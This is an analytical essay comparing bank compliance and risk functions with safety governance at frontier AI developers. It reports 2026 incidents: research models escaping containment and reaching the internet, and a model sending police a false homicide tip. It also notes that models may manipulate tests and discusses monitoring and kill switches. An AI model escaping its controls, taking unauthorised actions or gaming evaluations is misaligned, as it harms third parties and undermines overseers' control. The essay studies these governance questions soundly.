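In July 2025 the British government and the two regulators consulted on simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses. A significant majority wanted to remove the Certification Regime from statute. Large firms complained of thousands of annual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification encouraged accountability below the top level.

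The regulators made the smaller changes first. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists 24 April 2026 as the effective date for most of them, including those to criminal record checks, temporary appointments and statements of responsibilities. Changes covering non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, followed on 1 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The regulators were reducing paperwork while widening the range of conduct covered.

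On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed much larger cuts. About 139,000 people would no longer need certificates, although their employers would still have to check that they were competent and suitable. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment rather than seek approval. The FCA expects the package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the larger changes also depend on Parliament.

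The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer means of preventing harm. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that firms might appoint unsuitable people. Notified managers would keep the same duties, so the change mainly weakens the check on who gets the job. This matters most for control functions, because a chief executive who wants a pliant CRO or head of compliance is a poor judge of whether a candidate is independent enough. An outside regulator, by contrast, has no stake in the bank's profits.

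### Whether liability breeds defensive records

Michael Power's criticism of internal control applies more strongly when a manager can be fined personally. A head of compliance who must show that she took reasonable steps has good reason to record every warning she gives. She may send ten cautious e-mails about a doubtful product instead of having one difficult argument with the head of sales. Those e-mails protect her even if the product later harms customers.

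The complaints about certificates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A statute required banks to produce that paperwork every year, so they would have done it even if nobody feared a fine. Firms also had reason to stress the burden to the government, which had offered to reduce it. In the PRA's earlier survey, 89% of firms said the Certification Regime covered the right people.

There is better evidence of fear in hiring. Some firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in the references that banks must exchange, and employees were therefore sensitive about such comments. Others thought it was tempting to replace a senior manager with someone from a similar background, because the regulators would probably approve that person. The PRA had no figures that could confirm or refute this.

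Liability may also lead firms to write down too little. A bank must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, who held some 7,850 functions, or about one notice a year for every 2,200 functions. Senior managers may have behaved very well, but firms may also have handled some breaches informally because they knew a formal warning could end a career.

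Other findings suggest that the records were useful. Some firms said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff and clarified the board's responsibilities, and 97% said they had built it into their ordinary work to some degree. The PRA reported that early nervousness had faded. *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*, by the banks' trade association UK Finance, credited the regime with "a better environment of healthy challenge and openness". These are again the views of firms and their representatives, and none measures how often a control officer stopped something harmful.

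A more direct test would compare disputes before and after 2016 to see whether heads of compliance and CROs blocked more proposals or merely recorded more objections. The 2026 proposals would remove much of the routine paperwork but keep the test of reasonable steps, so senior managers would have as much reason as before to write records with a future investigator in mind.

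## Does the split fit frontier AI hazards that no rule yet covers?

A bank's compliance officers have thousands of rules to check, and its risk managers have decades of data on past losses. Frontier AI companies have a few new laws, some policies they wrote themselves, and almost no data on the disasters they most want to avoid. In 2026, their models did things that neither the laws nor the policies clearly covered.

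The idea of organising AI companies like banks is older than these laws. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that it was often unclear whether researchers and engineers or the legal and compliance department should manage risk at an AI company. He proposed the three lines model, expecting it to close gaps in risk coverage and help directors oversee managers. But compliance staff at the time would have had few AI rules to check the company against.

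### Outside rules, self-written thresholds and uncovered hazards

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, endorsed the bill and listed its main duties. A large developer must publish a summary of catastrophic risks before deploying a powerful new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and protect whistleblowers. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or pay a penalty. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

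The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply.

Developers also set thresholds for their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model at that level, Astra. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

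Some hazards appear in neither the law nor developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The harm must be severe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An AI agent that sends a stranger a false message to finish a task falls far below that threshold. Laws on fraud or computer misuse might apply, but legislators wrote them for people who intend what they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a broader view of safety, counting biased outputs that worsen inequality among the safety risks of frontier AI.

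### A rulebook the company writes

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the company writes some of the rules that its compliance officers check it against. The EU code works similarly. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework drawn mainly from the code's safety and security chapter, with placeholder sections for a developer to complete.

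A bank also sets its own risk limits, but a trading desk that exceeds one has usually not broken the law. Under SB 53, a threshold that an AI company sets for itself can become a legal duty. This gives the company a reason to promise less, just as a bank could reduce its compliance risk on paper by weakening its code of conduct.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep their legal promises in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary for the EU code, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy on catastrophic risk separate. Presumably the state can enforce only the legal document, so a company can put its more ambitious promises in the other one, where breaking them has milder consequences. But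 the arrangement also has an honest purpose, because lawyers would probably remove the experimental promises if every promise carried a penalty.

The older policy has become less binding too. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot follow the second list alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Even if this is right, a compliance officer has fewer firm commitments to test. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But the board must approve each change and the company publishes the differences, so it can't quietly lower a standard it has just missed.

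### OpenAI's pause in September

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of an isolated test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

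On 20 September another research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

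A compliance officer could easily check the 30-minute deadline. If it applied to this run, OpenAI missed it by more than an hour and a half. Slow decisions may not have been the only reason, since the company's "kill switch" also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

It is less clear whether the incident fell under the framework OpenAI wrote for the law. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, if the danger comes from the model getting around oversight. OpenAI treats research as an earlier stage than internal use, so the framework might not cover a model still in training, even though its definition of loss of control includes evading the developer's controls.

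Deciding how long to pause was a matter for risk managers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no figure for it. A bank's risk officer makes similar decisions but usually has a written limit to refer to.

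### Anthropic's October report

In October Anthropic reported four categories of unintended actions by its models, some of them on federal, state and local agency websites. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which directed AI firms to secure their systems. The company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

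These actions are mostly hazards that no rule yet covers. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophes, while a false tip wastes a detective's time. Anthropic judged the behaviour less severe than that in some earlier incidents. It still matters to a risk manager, because a model that exceeds its instructions on a police website might do the same where mistakes do more harm.

A compliance officer would have had a firmer basis for objecting if the company had had a broad rule of its own, such as a ban on unauthorised action on other people's systems. British regulators relied on similarly broad principles when they fined Barclays over LIBOR.

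### The dispute over research testing in the EU

The incidents also raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to tests inside a company. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may arise from development as well as from use.

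Neither reply is conclusive. A company that meant to test a model in isolation did not plan a real-world test, even if the model reached a real website. And the duty to address risks from development may begin only once the company intends to sell that model in the EU, and some research models are never sold.

For a compliance officer, this is an unsettled legal question, like the one about the bank's early repayment fee. She can ask the regulator, or recommend that the company act as if the law applied. The risk manager's work should not change with the answer, because the model is equally dangerous whether or not the law applies.

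### Risk and compliance posts at two developers

Developers that sign the EU code are expected to assign the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of systemic risk to particular people or bodies, which resembles the three lines model. OpenAI's structure is fairly close to a bank's. The posts in its *Frontier Governance Framework* include a Chief Compliance Officer, a General Counsel, a Chief Information Security Officer, a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems. Legal and compliance reviews check whether the risk management functions follow the framework, and the legal department oversees updates to it.

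Anthropic gives much of this work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. The closest equivalents to a bank's posts are as follows.

| Role in a bank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Head of Preparedness and Head of Safety Systems, with an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer |
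| Head of compliance | Chief Compliance Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer for the company's own policy, with separate documents for legal requirements |
| Executive who accepts the risk | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Board oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trust elects most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, so the board that oversees decisions about risk includes one of the two people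 who make them.

### The argument for two functions

The case for giving an AI developer separate compliance and risk functions depends on four premises:

1. The company has rules that somebody can check its conduct against.
2. Staff can measure the dangers well enough to set limits on them.
3. The people who check and measure are independent of those who build and sell the models, and expert enough to understand them.
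4. They can stop work.
5. Therefore a compliance function and a separate risk management function would together keep the company within the law and its dangers within acceptable limits.

The first two premises explain why there should be two functions, because each premise is the basis for one function's main task. Any control function needs the other two premises, however the company organises it.

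### Whether there are enough rules to check

Compliance officers already have plenty to check, such as whether the company reported an incident within 15 days. OpenAI has also promised to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and to publish important changes to its framework within 30 days. These rules are precise, and someone who isn't busy preparing the next model should track the deadlines.

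But most of these rules cover what a company writes down, publishes and reports, not how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic pays for an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, and says the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company with perfect records could pass such a review even if its model were dangerous. Michael Power feared this outcome from audits of internal control.

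Developers' policies do include promises about substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can put suitable protections in place. A compliance officer can check whether the company halted, but she has to rely on technical staff to determine whether the capability has appeared. So the first premise is true, but the rules it refers to cover only part of the danger.

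### Whether staff can measure the danger

Bank supervisors can check a value-at-risk (VaR) model against 250 days of trading results, but nobody can test an estimate of AI catastrophe this way. If each new model carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a 12% chance of releasing 20 models without one (0.9²⁰). If the chance were 1% per model, the company would have about an 82% chance of doing so. A clean record of 20 releases would therefore not be enough to settle which figure is closer to the truth. VaR models also fail when the past is a poor guide, but they can at least draw on historical data.

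Other industries estimate the risk of rare disasters by studying the parts of a system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing risk management before the final training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If each layer failed one time in 10 and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single weakness defeated all four one time in 100, they would fail together about 100 times as often. Banks underestimated their risk in a similar way when they assumed that losses on different desks were unrelated.

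Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of estimating probabilities. Their tests are useful but imprecise. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools might bring out more. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It calls its thresholds for harmful manipulation and most of its thresholds for loss of control "exploratory". Loss of control is the category closest to the incidents of 2026.

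Anthropic has one numerical threshold. The company would treat AI research as largely automated if, among other signs, progress in AI doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In its example, models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic would still have to judge how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from new staff or more computers.

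Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem that bonds and currencies do not pose. Risk managers at Barings faced a similar problem with Nick Leeson, whose reports showed very little risk.

Smaller incidents are easier to measure than catastrophes. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month and its monitors find 200 unauthorised actions on other people's websites, or two per 100,000 tasks. The company could set a limit of one per 100,000 and restrict the agents until they met it. A manager could check this limit as easily as one on a trading desk. But a false police tip and a serious intrusion would count equally towards it, and any incident the monitors missed would go uncounted, so the company would also need to rank incidents by severity and test its monitors. For smaller hazards that no rule covers, the second premise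 is therefore more plausible than for catastrophes.

### Whether reviewers can be independent and expert

A few months after his first proposal, Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that senior managers could capture the auditors and that the benefits depended on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

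Guarding against one of these dangers can worsen the other. The people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who trained it, while an outsider may not know which questions to ask. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different departments, so it probably has the knowledge to assess a model, but its members are less clearly separate from the business than a bank's risk managers should be. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the public Risk Reports, which the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve.

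Tying pay to company results threatens a reviewer's independence more at an AI developer than at a bank. The Basel Committee accepted bonuses for compliance staff linked to the results of the whole bank because blocking one sale hardly affects those results. An AI developer may depend on a few models for most of its income, so a reviewer who delays one could noticeably reduce the value of her own shares or bonus.

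Both companies use outsiders to make up for some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But it guarantees such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also shows the full report to at least 200 employees. Many of them will have the expertise to spot a weak argument, and 200 people are harder to pressure than one officer.

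AI may also make reviewers less independent. Anthropic expects that its models might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, in which case reviewers would rely on evidence from the systems they were assessing, or from closely related ones. Anthropic's answer is to hold that evidence to very high standards and to consider whether a model has tampered with it.

### Whether reviewers can stop work

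OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop, 日本時事新聞 reports. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically. That automatic stop is stronger than most bank risk limits, because nobody has to persuade the head of a trading desk first.

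Other decisions still need someone with the authority to make them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the commercial company, although many of the foundation's directors do. Stokel-Walker describes the committee's power as one over releases, but the September incident happened during training.

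At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it doesn't give the officer the protection from dismissal that a bank's chief risk officer should have. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't clearly state who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

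Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode suggests that directors need support from staff and investors to enforce an unpopular decision. It doesn't show how a dispute over a dangerous model would end, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

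OpenAI's pause and its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a developer will sometimes stop profitable work. In both cases management announced the decision as its own. Neither company has published a case in which a safety officer wanted to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to release, which would be a harder test. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for automatic stops but largely untested for disputes.

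### One combined function

A developer could instead put compliance and risk management in one department. The same incident often raises questions of both compliance and risk. After a model reaches the internet without permission, the developer must decide whether staff followed the procedure, whether to notify a state and whether training can safely continue. A single team would investigate once and be less likely to assume that a hazard no rule covers was another department's problem. Developers also have few people who understand both the models and the rules.

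Anthropic's arrangement for its own policy is close to this. Its weakness is that one officer can help write a rule, interpret it and approve the decision it governs. The company partly addresses this weakness by letting employees report a suspected breach to someone other than the officer, or to a board member if the report concerns the officer's own conduct.

A combined team might also neglect a rule violation that seemed harmless. If an incident report to California fell due while the team was investigating a serious security flaw, the staff might reasonably think the flaw mattered more, but the law would still require the report within 15 days. A compliance officer with her own reporting line could send it while the others kept working. Credit Suisse's experience gives little reason to think that merging or splitting departments would by itself improve technical judgments.

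### Safety arguments, reviewed case by case

In the other alternative, the developer writes an argument that a particular use of a particular model is safe enough, with evidence for each step, and reviewers look for mistakes. Anthropic now builds its recommendations for the industry around such arguments, because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also records why it considers the risks of a model acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning.

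For example, a developer might argue that it can safely let a model search the internet during training:

1. If the model starts to misbehave, the monitors will notice within 15 minutes.
2. Staff will stop the run within another 30 minutes.
3. The model cannot do serious damage in 45 minutes.
4. Therefore the training is safe enough.

OpenAI's run on 20 September took two and a half hours to stop, which would count heavily against the second step. Reviewers would ask for a faster way to stop it, or for evidence that the model could not do serious damage even in two and a half hours. They might also reject the third step for a model like Astra.

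This method suits hazards that no rule covers because the developer has to show that nothing serious is likely to go wrong. If the model sent a false message to the police, that would weaken the developer's argument that the model stays within its instructions, even if no law or threshold covered such messages.

It is also easier to abuse than a fixed rule. The people who want to train or release the model usually write the argument, and a skilled author can make weak evidence look convincing. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The company would ultimately like outside bodies, probably under national regulation, to decide which developers must submit arguments and which arguments are good enough. Until then, the method depends even more than risk limits do on reviewers who are expert, independent and able to refuse approval.

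Compliance work is still needed after a safety argument is accepted, because the company has to keep each step of the argument true. If the argument relies on the developer stopping a training run within 30 minutes, someone should regularly trigger a false alarm and time the response. That person should not have helped write the argument or work for the team whose training would have to stop.
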